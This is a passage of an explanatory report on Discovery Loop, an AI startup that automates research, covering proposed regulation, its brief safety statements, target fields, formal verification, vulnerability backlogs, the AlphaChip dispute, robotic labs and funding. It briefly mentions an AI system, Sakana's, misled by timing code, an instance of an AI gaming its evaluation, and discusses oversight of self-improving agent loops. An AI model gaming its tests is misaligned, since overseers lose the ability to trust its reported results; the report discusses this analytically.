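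A definition based on staff or revenue would therefore miss a small company that trains a very capable model, while one based on compute could include it. But the same rules would burden a small company more. If risk assessments and outside evaluators occupied ten employees, that would be almost a quarter of Discovery Loop's staff but a tiny fraction of Anthropic's. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", a term for rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by basing duties on what a model can do, though someone would first have to test it.

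Representative Greg Casar's proposal would affect Discovery Loop the most seriously. In September, Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw AI far more capable than people, ban systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause advanced AI development. Congress has not passed it. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026).

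A ban on recursive self-improvement could apply to companies of any size unless it exempted small ones. Its reach would depend on how it defined the term. If the term meant any AI that helps build better AI, the ban would cover Discovery Loop's first project and much of the work at every large laboratory, including AlphaEvolve's contribution to training Gemini. Under Dean's stricter definition, the company could still use agents to improve an MRI reader. But its plan to be its own first customer would be at risk, because it wants its agents' discoveries to improve the system that makes them.

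### What the company has said about safety

Discovery Loop's public statements on safety are brief. On 5 August, its home page gave the goal of building AI that acts as a "deeply positive, empowering force for humanity", but the company did not explain there how it would test its systems or limit what they can do. There was no safety policy or risk assessment on that page or in the December post, in which Dean says the company has begun sharing early results with a small group of other companies. In December the website's menu linked to pages on the company's approach, mission, team, blog and jobs, and the only policies linked at the bottom were on privacy and terms of use.

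Dean has said a little more in person. In August he told Song that many of the answers to AI's risks lie outside technology, and that society should use legislation and regulation to make clear what it does not want these models to do. He also wanted it to encourage the uses it does want, 刘 reports. He supported regulation in general but did not endorse a particular bill or commit the company to anything. When he explained the company's legal form, he talked about sharing discoveries, not about safety.

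The company may have unpublished internal rules, and its silence is not evidence that it opposes outside testing. A useful policy would state which changes agents may make to their own tools without a person's approval, and what tests a new model must pass before it helps to build another. It would also name someone with the authority to stop the loops.

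## The fields it wants to reach after machine learning

Discovery Loop takes its long-term targets from the fourteen Grand Challenges for engineering, which a committee of the US National Academy of Engineering chose in 2008. The committee included Google's co-founder Larry Page. Discovery Loop names six of the challenges on its website: better medicines, health informatics (the use of medical records and other health data), affordable solar power, clean water, a secure cyberspace and new tools for scientific research. In 2019 Dean organised a talk around the list at Google's developer conference.

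In his launch thread, he covered more fields than the website does but promised less. He wrote, in the posts reprinted by Jacobs and Dean, that the approach could help with "important subproblems" in nearly all fourteen challenges, which also include fusion power, carbon storage and preventing nuclear terror. Solving a subproblem may still leave much of the challenge unsolved. For example, a better filter would help to provide clean water, but a town without water also needs pipes and someone to pay for them.

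Others have described the targets slightly differently. On its page *Discovery Loop*, the investor Radical Ventures lists engineering, medicine, materials design and clean energy. Press reports have mentioned computer hardware, drugs and new materials. The company has published no timetable for any of these fields and has not said which will come first after machine learning.

Discovery Loop's only stated condition is that a problem be a "learning loop with measurable outcomes". This excludes few problems, because people can measure almost anything if they wait long enough. The output of a new solar cell takes minutes to measure, but a buyer also wants to know whether the cell will still work in 25 years. Engineers can keep the cell in hot, damp air for several weeks and estimate its lifetime from the damage. An agent that worked only from that estimate might find a cell that survives the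 test but later fails on a roof.

### How each target gets its score

An experiment can get its score from running code, a simulation or physical work. Running code is usually quickest, and when the product is software, it tests the product itself. A simulation tests a model of the product, which may be wrong. Physical work tests the real product but takes longer and costs more. Discovery Loop has not classified its targets this way, but most of them would need more than one kind of test.

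| Target | Running code | Simulation | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secure cyberspace | Attack a program or prove it safe | Rehearse an attack on a model of a network | Rarely needed |
| Health informatics | Predict outcomes in old patient records | Model how a disease spreads | See whether patients do better |
| Tools of discovery | Test research software | Lay out a chip or an instrument | Build it and use it |
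| Solar energy | Forecast output from weather records | Estimate how a material absorbs light | Make the cell and age it |
| Clean water | Find leaks in sensor records | Model the flow through a filter | Run dirty water through it for months |
| Better medicines | Search data on existing drugs | Predict how a molecule binds to a protein | Test it on cells, animals and people |

### Proofs and flaws in software

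A software library that opens files from strangers should not crash, whatever the files contain. Developers usually check this by fuzzing, which means running a program that feeds the library huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and watches for crashes. But even a billion inputs are a tiny share of the possibilities, since a 100-byte file can have about 10²⁴¹ different contents.

Formal verification is a stronger check because it proves mathematically that no input in a given range causes a crash. Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026) explains that it used to be too expensive for almost everyone. Verifying seL4, the core of a small operating system, took experts 20 person-years. In October, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source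 libraries in a project with the verification company Theorem.

The libraries already had fuzzing tests, which are small programs that pass an input to the library. The system automatically turned these tests into formal statements, according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). Claude then had to prove that the test program would run without crashing on any input of up to 64 megabytes, and the proof checker Rocq verified each step. The proofs came to about 180 million lines in total. A program of 18,000 machine instructions needed roughly 600,000 lines, or about 33 per instruction. While working on the proofs, Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them.

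Writing machine-checked proofs is close to an ideal experimental loop. An agent learns quickly whether its proof is valid, and a thousand agents can each work on a different library at the same time. A proof checker is also much harder to fool than the timing code that misled Sakana's system.

A proof checker can still check the wrong statement. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 test programs and a model of one type of computer, so they do not cover parts of a library that the tests never reach. A library that never crashes may still return wrong answers. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficult part is describing what a program should do and which assumptions are safe. An agent can help write that description, but someone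 who knows the program's purpose has to judge it.

Finding software security flaws has also become easy, and the backlog is in the work that follows. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, which began in April 2026, uses the company's strongest models to look for security flaws in important software. By 2 November it had produced 37,966 candidates. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude has produced, before anyone has checked it.

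The security company VulnCheck compared these discoveries with the repairs in Anthropic's public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ledger held 5,276 flaws, excluding duplicates and withdrawn entries. Of these, 217 were marked "fixed", 193 had not yet gone to the software's maintainers, and the other 4,866 were with maintainers but not marked as fixed. Between 8 September and 2 November, the total number of candidates grew by 11,813 and the number of fixes by 15, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

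The count of 217 is too low. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, found that Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 flaws that maintainers have patched, including those 217. He also points out that VulnCheck sells vulnerability data, and that outsiders cannot count flaws Anthropic's corporate partners fix privately in their own products. But 629 is only 12 percent of the 5,087 flaws on the dashboard that had been sent to maintainers.

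A backlog also forms earlier, at Anthropic itself. In *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), Anthropic wrote that it had found over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities in six months, but its reviewers had managed to check only about 6,000. That is roughly 160 new candidates and 33 reviews a day. Anthropic has since sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who asked for them, which moves the checking to people who are often volunteers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the file-transfer tool curl, has published 34 of the reports he received. By VulnCheck's count, he had rejected 19, confirmed six as minor flaws and not yet assessed the other nine.

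If Discovery Loop works on security, finding flaws faster would add little. Agents that confirm a flaw, write a patch and show that it breaks nothing else would be more useful, though a maintainer would still have to trust the patch enough to accept it.

### Chip layout and the dispute over AlphaChip

The founders know chip design better than the other fields that depend on simulation. Dean and Le co-wrote *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021), which introduced the method that Google later named AlphaChip.

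One block of a chip can contain hundreds of large components, mostly memory, and millions of small logic cells. Arranging them badly makes the wires between them longer, which slows the signals and wastes power, and may force too many wires through the same spot. There are about 10²⁵⁶⁸ ways to arrange 1,000 components on 1,000 squares, so no computer can try them all.

AlphaChip treats the layout as a board game. A neural network reads the list of components and connections, then places the large components on a grid one at a time. A simpler program positions the small cells in clusters. The system then calculates a score:

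*R* = −(wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density)

Congestion measures how crowded the wires are, density measures how crowded the components are, and engineers choose the weights λ and γ. Reinforcement learning raises the probability of choices that led to good scores, much as it did for Zoph and Le's controller. Google first trained the network on other chip blocks, so it had some experience before it started on a new one. Mirhoseini and colleagues reported that it produced layouts in under six hours that matched or beat those of human experts on all the main measures.

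The score is only an estimate. Commercial design software can calculate the delay and power of a layout much more accurately, but it takes hours, which is too slow for a search that tries many thousands of layouts. The finished chip comes back from the factory months later.

In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, rebuilt the parts of the method that Google had not released and tested it against older ones. A commercial tool generally did better, as did simulated annealing, which moves components at random and accepts worse layouts less often as it runs. The researchers also found that AlphaChip's score was only weakly related to the quality of the finished design. In 2023, Kahng withdrew a commentary praising Google's method that *Nature* had published alongside the original paper. Igor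 Markov, another chip-design researcher, argued in *The False Dawn* (2023) that Google's paper omitted details needed to check it.

Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024) that the San Diego team had skipped the training on other blocks, used one-twentieth as many machines to collect experience and half as many graphics chips, and stopped before the network had finished learning. They also objected to the test designs, which used older manufacturing technology than Google's chips, and noted that Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. *Nature* investigated and let the original paper stand, with an addendum. By then Google had used AlphaChip in three generations of its AI chips. In the newest, it placed 25 blocks with wires 6.2 percent shorter than in the human team's layouts.

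The reply is convincing about the San Diego test, since a method that depends on experience will do badly without it. Google's repeated use of AlphaChip is good evidence that the layouts work, but weaker evidence that reinforcement learning was the reason. Simulated annealing or a commercial tool might have done as well with the same compute, and outsiders cannot check this on Google's secret designs. Li and Talwalkar's random search raised a similar doubt about architecture search. An independent team could settle the question by running every method on the same modern chip blocks with equal compute, and including AlphaChip's earlier training.

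Discovery Loop would face this problem in any field where its score comes from a simulation. A customer that designs chips could at least finish a few of Discovery Loop's layouts with its own software and compare them with its engineers' work.

### A laboratory run by robots

New materials and medicines eventually need physical tests, which robots can sometimes carry out. In *A multimodal robotic platform for multi-element electrocatalyst discovery* (2025), Zhang, Ren and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology described a robotic laboratory called CRESt. They used it to search for a cheaper catalyst for fuel cells that run on formate, a simple salt. These cells normally need a lot of palladium, an expensive metal.

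CRESt uses a language model to turn what papers report about each element into numbers, then uses these to narrow the range of recipes to try. It chooses the next recipe by Bayesian optimisation, a statistical method that favours experiments likely to beat the best result so far or to reduce uncertainty about untested recipes. A robot mixes the ingredients, another device heats them very briefly to form the catalyst, and an automated station measures how well the catalyst works. The results and the researchers' comments guide the next choice.

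In three months, CRESt tried more than 900 recipes and ran 3,500 tests. The best catalyst contained eight elements and delivered 9.3 times as much power per dollar as pure palladium. The researchers put it in a working fuel cell, which set a record for power density with a quarter of the precious metal used in earlier devices. This result is stronger evidence than a good score in a simulation, although a commercial catalyst would also have to last for years.

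The laboratory averaged about 39 tests a day. AutoML-Zero, the system that evolved small learning programs, could do as many tests in less than two seconds on one processor core as CRESt did in three months. CRESt therefore had to choose its experiments much more carefully.

It could also get different results from the same recipe, which rarely happens with software. A sample might be a millimetre out of shape, or a pipette might have moved something. The researchers added cameras and a model to spot such faults and suggest corrections, but people still did most of the debugging.

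### Waiting for the cells

Measuring a catalyst's current is quick, so the task suits a robot, but tests on living cells can take weeks. If a research team spends one week analysing results and planning the next experiment, then two weeks testing drugs on cells, each cycle takes 21 days. Using AI to cut the week of analysis and planning to an hour would shorten the cycle to 14 days and one hour, so the team could complete about 26 cycles a year instead of 17.

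That is far short of the 168-fold gain in Dean's Stanford example. 刘 then warns that in many sciences the laboratory still determines how fast research moves. Testing a thousand drugs side by side would give the team far more results every fortnight, but the next round would not start any sooner.

*Conjecture Machines* (2026), a Google DeepMind discussion based on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, warns that agents can now produce ideas easily but testing them is still slow and expensive, so for much of science "the lab sets the pace". One example is José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, whose team spent most of a decade working out how a family of bacteria spreads resistance to antibiotics. In 2024 he described the problem to Google's Co-Scientist, which within two days gave five possible answers and ranked his team's unpublished one first.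 Penadés could recognise the answer because his laboratory had already tested it. A team without those results would still have needed many experiments to test the five ideas.

A common reply is that better simulations will leave fewer candidates to test, but someone still has to test the remaining ones physically. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 molecules work, and that a simulation passes 90 percent of the good ones and 1 percent of the bad ones. The laboratory then has to test about 109 molecules, 9 of which work. If the simulation passes 10 percent of the bad ones, the laboratory has to test about 1,000 to find the same 9. Google DeepMind says that AlphaEvolve's best-scoring materials are only leads until a chemist has made and measured them.

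Robots can shorten the laboratory's part of the cycle. If the cells in the two-week test need ten days to grow, and people spend the other four preparing samples and waiting for equipment, a robot might cut those four days to half a day. With the faster analysis, the whole cycle would then take about ten and a half days, half its original length. Getting below ten days would require a different test. Google DeepMind, Ginkgo Bioworks and Lila Sciences are all investing in automated laboratories, but the DeepMind researchers warn that such laboratories are expensive, at an early stage and suitable for only some fields.

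Some laboratories can also collect more data per hour. In *Flow-driven data intensification to accelerate autonomous inorganic materials discovery* (2025), Delgado-Licona, Abolhasani and colleagues made quantum dots, tiny crystals that emit light, from liquids flowing through a thin tube. Earlier systems waited for each mixture to settle before measuring it. Theirs changed the mixture continuously and measured it throughout, which produced at least ten times as much data. The method works for fast reactions in liquids, but not for a cell culture that has to grow for ten days.

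The most promising answer for medicine may be to run fewer, better experiments. If good choices cut the number of two-week rounds from six to three, the project would take six weeks instead of twelve, even with cells growing at the same rate. Gary Peltz of Stanford University looked for existing drugs that might treat liver fibrosis, a form of scarring. He chose two from his own reading, and Co-Scientist chose three. Neither of his drugs worked in human liver cells, but two of Co-Scientist's blocked the scarring and helped the cells regenerate.

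That is encouraging but far from conclusive. If all five drugs had been equally likely to work, there would have been a 30 percent chance that both successes came from Co-Scientist's three. A drug that works in liver cells also still needs years of testing in patients. The developers of these tools do not present them as replacements for researchers. In May 2026 *Nature* published papers on Co-Scientist and a similar system from the research organisation FutureHouse, and Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) describes both as assistants.

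Discovery Loop has not announced a laboratory or a scientific partner. Dean says Jennifer Doudna, the biochemist who shared a Nobel Prize for the gene-editing tool CRISPR, is an investor, but he mentions no joint research with her. He also does not identify the companies that have seen Discovery Loop's early results or the "future directions" that some of its loops are exploring.

Discovery Loop could rent time in a robotic laboratory or work with a drug maker that already has the equipment and staff, rather than build its own laboratory. Google DeepMind, for example, has set up a laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre in London. Such arrangements take time to negotiate, and the partner would control how quickly experiments ran. The company could expand into software security and chip design with only the computers it already rents.

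## The money, the hiring and the computing power

Discovery Loop raised $1.2 billion in its seed round, so it can afford to rent a great deal of computing power. The venture capital firms Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led the round, and Lightspeed, Kleiner Perkins, Doerr Capital, Alphabet and more than 200 individuals also invested. Dean calls the round oversubscribed, meaning investors offered more money than the company accepted.

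He names seven of the individuals. Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on neural networks. Vint Cerf helped design the internet's basic protocols, Raquel Urtasun founded the self-driving company Waabi, and John Hennessy, a computer architect, became Alphabet's chairman in 2018. The other two are Jennifer Doudna and Fei-Fei Li.

Several of these investors already had ties to the founders or to each other. Hinton and Cerf worked at Google for years, and John Doerr of Doerr Capital joined its board in 1999. Jacobs describes Li in *Radical Reads* as a scientific partner of Radical Ventures. These people can judge the founders' abilities better than a stranger could, so their support is some evidence for the plan, though not very independent evidence. Dean does not say how much any of them invested.

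### A valuation nobody has confirmed

Discovery Loop has not disclosed its valuation, the price investors put on the whole business. In August, Business Insider reported talks to raise about $1 billion at a valuation of around $10 billion, according to *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research* (Stanciuc, 2026). The final round was $1.2 billion, so the valuation may have changed too. FutureSearch, which publishes forecasts, treated the talks as unconfirmed and left open whether the round set a share price. Startups often raise early money through agreements that convert into shares later, at a price that depends on the next round.

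The investors bought 12 percent of the company if the $10 billion valuation included the new money, or 10.7 percent if it didn't. Investors in an ordinary seed round get around 20 percent, so the founders gave up an unusually small share for a very large sum.

The valuation also affects who can hold the company to its public purpose. At $10 billion, the 2 percent stake that shareholders need to sue the directors costs $200 million. If 200 individuals invested an average of $250,000, they would together own half a percent, too little to sue without help from the founders or a large fund.

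### Thirty-nine recruits

Dean writes that thousands of people applied for jobs within 24 hours of the launch. Before the company had an office, it held more than 400 interviews in person, mostly at a café. By December it had hired 39 people, fewer than one in ten of those interviewed if each interview was with a different person.

Dean says the company looks for people who collaborate instead of competing, can work on many kinds of problem and believe in the mission. The team includes several medallists from the International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, and many people who have founded companies or led important projects. Three members hold the ACM Prize in Computing, which honours early- and mid-career computer scientists. Dean and Ghemawat shared the prize for 2012. The third holder is presumably a recruit, but Dean does not name any of the 39.

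He mentions no chemist, biologist or other experimental scientist among them either. A team of programmers suits machine-learning research, where the founders already know which measurements to trust, but medicine and materials research also need people who can recognise that a sample is contaminated or that a quick test predicts little about the finished product. The company will have to hire such people, or find partners who employ them, before it can build good evaluators for those fields.

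Competition for AI researchers is fierce. Fortune (2026) spoke to three current and two former Google DeepMind employees, who said that Meta and Microsoft were attracting staff with cash-heavy offers and that other colleagues had left to get shares in OpenAI and Anthropic before those companies went public. They also described low morale and frustration with Google's position in the AI race. That should help Discovery Loop recruit from the founders' old employer, but it also helps competing laboratories.

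Discovery Loop can also offer shares. At a $10 billion valuation, 0.1% of the company is worth $10 million on paper. But a recruit could reasonably prefer shares in an established laboratory with large revenues, because those shares are easier to value and may soon be easier to sell.

### What Google supplies and what it may gain

Google published Pichai's and Hassabis's 5 August messages to staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Pichai wrote that Google would be "a founding investor and Cloud partner" of the new company. He added that the two companies would collaborate on a research framework for machine-learning systems and related infrastructure, but gave no details.

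GeekWire reports that Google will supply Discovery Loop with computing power for at least the first year. Wilson Sonsini (2026), the law firm that advised Discovery Loop on the launch, describes a long-term partnership with Alphabet for cloud and compute resources. Both accounts would be right if Google had promised capacity for a year and both sides expected to renew.

The companies have not said how much compute this covers, what it costs or whether Alphabet invested cash or cloud credits. Discovery Loop could spend credits only on Google's machines, so if much of Alphabet's share came as credits, it would have less than $1.2 billion for salaries and other suppliers.

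Google may recover much of its investment through its cloud business. Suppose Alphabet invested $100 million in cash and Discovery Loop then spent $500 million in a year on Google's cloud. Google would receive five times the investment in revenue and keep its shares in Discovery Loop, though it would have to pay for the chips and electricity. It might also use the joint research framework to train its own models more cheaply. At Google's size, a 1 percent saving on training could be worth more than a modest stake in a startup.

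The arrangement gives Discovery Loop machines without the delay of building a data centre. But Google is also a competitor, since Google DeepMind develops AlphaEvolve and Co-Scientist, which automate parts of the same experimental loop. If chips became scarce, Google would have to choose between its own researchers, its largest customers and a company of 43 people. Outsiders do not know whether Discovery Loop's contract guarantees capacity.

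Leaving Google could also become harder over time. If the company rents Google's AI chips, its agents will spend months tuning software for them, and much of that work would be useless on Nvidia's chips. Anthropic, which Google has also invested in, limits a similar dependence by using chips from Google, Amazon and Nvidia. Discovery Loop could do the same, but its 43 people would have to maintain several versions of their software.

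The founders' rights to their earlier work are unclear. Google normally owns what its employees invent at work, and it keeps those rights when they leave. Publishing a method does not give up those rights. Google published MapReduce in 2004 and obtained a patent on it in 2010. Anyone can use TensorFlow under its open licence, but the instructions Dean and Ghemawat wrote for agents that tune Google's libraries presumably belong to Google. They could write new instructions from their general knowledge but could not take the files.

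Neither company has said whether the founders received a licence, or who will own the results of the joint framework. Alphabet has little reason to sue a company it partly owns, but an outside customer that wants to build a product on Discovery Loop's methods might still ask for written proof that Google has no claim to them.

### An illustrative budget

Dean says the company raised the money to assemble its team and pursue its mission, and he stresses the value of giving staff "the right compute resources". In the launch thread that Jacobs reprinted, the first tasks were to find an office, hire people and start building infrastructure and AI models. The company has not published a budget, but its possible spending can be estimated from a few assumptions.

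Suppose each employee costs $1 million a year, including taxes and benefits, and a chip costs $2.50 an hour, or $21,900 if it runs all year. The table compares three ways of spending the round, with no revenue and no new investment.

| | Modest compute | Heavy compute | Heavy compute and a larger team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 43 at $1 million | 43 at $1 million | 150 at $3 million |
| Staff cost per year | $43 million | $43 million | $450 million |
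| Compute per year | $200 million | $500 million | $500 million |
| Other costs per year | $17 million | $17 million | $50 million |
| Chips running all year | 9,100 | 22,800 | 22,800 |
| Time until $1.2 billion runs out | 4.6 years | 2.1 years | 1.2 years |

The current team would cost less than 4 percent of the round each year, so compute will be the main expense unless the company grows quickly or has to match its rivals' best offers. The number of chips it can rent also depends on their price, which varies with the chip model and the length of the contract. For a year's rental, $500 million would cover 11,400 chips at $5 an hour each, or 38,000 at $1.50.

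Whether 22,800 chips is a lot depends on the size of the experiments. A small training run that uses eight chips for two hours costs $40 at $2.50 per chip-hour. At that rate, the 1,000 experiments an hour that Dean envisions, or 8.76 million a year, would cost about $350 million, which the company could afford. But a run that uses 800 chips for a week costs $336,000, and $500 million would buy fewer than 1,500 of them. The company can therefore run millions of small experiments or far fewer large ones, and it needs some large ones to find out whether the gains from the small ones persist at larger scale.

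Discovery Loop could instead use all its computing power to train a single model, leaving none for other experiments. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 22,800 chips could perform about 7 × 10²⁶ in a year, or about seven times the threshold in California's law on frontier AI.

The largest laboratories have far more chips. In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to one million of Google's AI chips, and it also has other suppliers. Discovery Loop's 22,800 chips would be about 2 percent of that million. The comparison is rough because chips differ in speed, but Discovery Loop could not close the gap at any plausible chip price.

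Discovery Loop compares better with larger laboratories when chips are counted per employee. With 22,800 chips, it would have about 530 for each of its 43 people. A laboratory with a million chips and 5,000 employees would have 200 per employee, and it would need many of those to answer its customers' questions. Dean may partly mean this when he compares the scale of his company's experiments with that of much larger organisations.

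### Products and customers

Discovery Loop has not announced a product. Dean writes only that it has started sharing early results with a small group of companies that are excited about the work. He does not say whether they are paying. *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* (2026) reports that TechCrunch noted how little he had disclosed about what the company intends to sell.

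These companies could be useful even if they pay nothing, because they can quickly find out whether the results work on software other than Discovery Loop's own.

An obvious first business would be cutting other companies' computing costs. Suppose a customer spends $1 billion a year on compute and Discovery Loop cuts the bill by 1 percent, about the share of Gemini's training time that AlphaEvolve saved. If Discovery Loop keeps a quarter of the saving, it earns $2.5 million a year. It would need 224 such customers to cover the $560 million annual cost of the heavy-compute plan with the present team, but few companies spend $1 billion a year on compute. If it cut each bill by 10 percent, 23 customers would be enough.

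Larger savings are possible in code that experts have not tuned, but the companies with the biggest computing bills usually employ such experts. Discovery Loop could also sell access to its agents, or license a new material or drug. A successful drug can earn billions of dollars, but only after years of trials, which would probably continue after the seed funding ran out.

### Other well-funded startups

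At least one other young AI company has this much money. LeCun's AMI Labs raised a $1.03 billion seed round in March 2026, four months after it was founded, Stanciuc reports. Its founder is similarly famous, but its technical plan is different. It works on world models, which predict how physical surroundings will change. The two companies have personal ties. LeCun has invested in Discovery Loop, and Vinyals has joined LeCun's new venture fund.

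Recursive Superintelligence's aim is closer to Discovery Loop's. Richard Socher, a former chief scientist at the software company Salesforce, leads it and wants to build AI that improves itself and automates the discovery of knowledge. The company has raised more than $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion. GV, Alphabet's venture capital arm, led the round, so Alphabet has money in both companies. If Business Insider's figure was right, investors valued Discovery Loop at more than twice as much, even though Dean is much more cautious about how far self-improvement can go.

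Periodic Labs, which also wants to speed up scientific research with AI, raised a $300 million seed round in September 2025. Andreessen Horowitz led it, and Bloomberg had reported an expected valuation of $1 billion before the new money, according to SiliconANGLE's *Periodic Labs raises $300M to accelerate scientific research with AI* (2025). Jeff Dean, then still at Google, was one of the individual investors. Periodic chose to build its own laboratories for materials research from the start. If Discovery Loop moves into materials, Periodic could become a competitor or a partner, and Dean may have a financial interest in both.

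Discovery Loop's funding round was four times as large as Periodic's, although Periodic planned to pay for physical laboratories as well as computers. The difference may reflect the founders' fame, the amount of compute they want, or how much more investors were willing to pay for AI companies a year later.

### What the price rests on

Radical Ventures bases its case for investing mainly on the founders. It argues that automating the scientific method will take state-of-the-art models running on some of the largest computer systems, and that few teams have the founders' experience with chips, models and widely used products. The founders made a similar pitch. One of their slides was titled "Management/Team Building experience", according to The AI Corner, and Dean enjoyed compiling a list of people from their teams who later founded companies.

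This argument is reasonable for the first two years, when the main tasks are to hire good engineers and build reliable infrastructure. The founders have done both before, and the rush of applications suggests that their reputations attract people as well as money.

Venture investors can also accept a high risk of failure if a success would be large enough. A fund that puts the same amount into ten companies gets its money back if nine fail and one returns ten times the investment. For an investor who bought in at a $10 billion valuation, Discovery Loop would have to be worth $100 billion to return that much, or $200 billion if later funding rounds halved the investor's share. This would be hard for a company without a product to achieve, but several AI companies are already worth more.

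Sceptics point out that Wilson Sonsini listed both lead investors and the other four institutions on 5 August, when the company had four people, no office and no results. If the investors agreed on a valuation of about $10 billion around then, they based it on the plan and the founders, which works out at $2.5 billion per founder. The 5,000 improvement loops, which BNN Bloomberg (2026) reported with the news of the round, came later and probably had little effect on the price. *Jeff Dean’s Discovery Loop Raises $1.2 Billion Seed Round* also describes the round as priced on pedigree and as a sign of how far the meaning of "seed" has stretched.

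The founders' record is also weaker evidence about sales. MapReduce and the Google File System were enormously valuable, but Google's advertising business funded them and their first users were colleagues, whereas Discovery Loop will have to persuade outside customers to pay.

Founders can also leave. Thinking Machines Lab, another AI startup with famous founders, raised $2 billion in 2025. Six months later, one of its founders, Barret Zoph, who had worked with Le on the first architecture search, moved to OpenAI. Dean and Ghemawat have worked together for about three decades, so an early split seems less likely here, but an investor who is paying mainly for four people loses a lot if one leaves.

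Both sides largely agree that the founders account for most of the price, and the sceptics are right that the company had little else to value in August. Whether the price was too high depends on results the company did not yet have. If it spends $560 million a year, it will need revenue or more investment by early 2029, and new investors will be able to ask what it produced with the first $1.2 billion.
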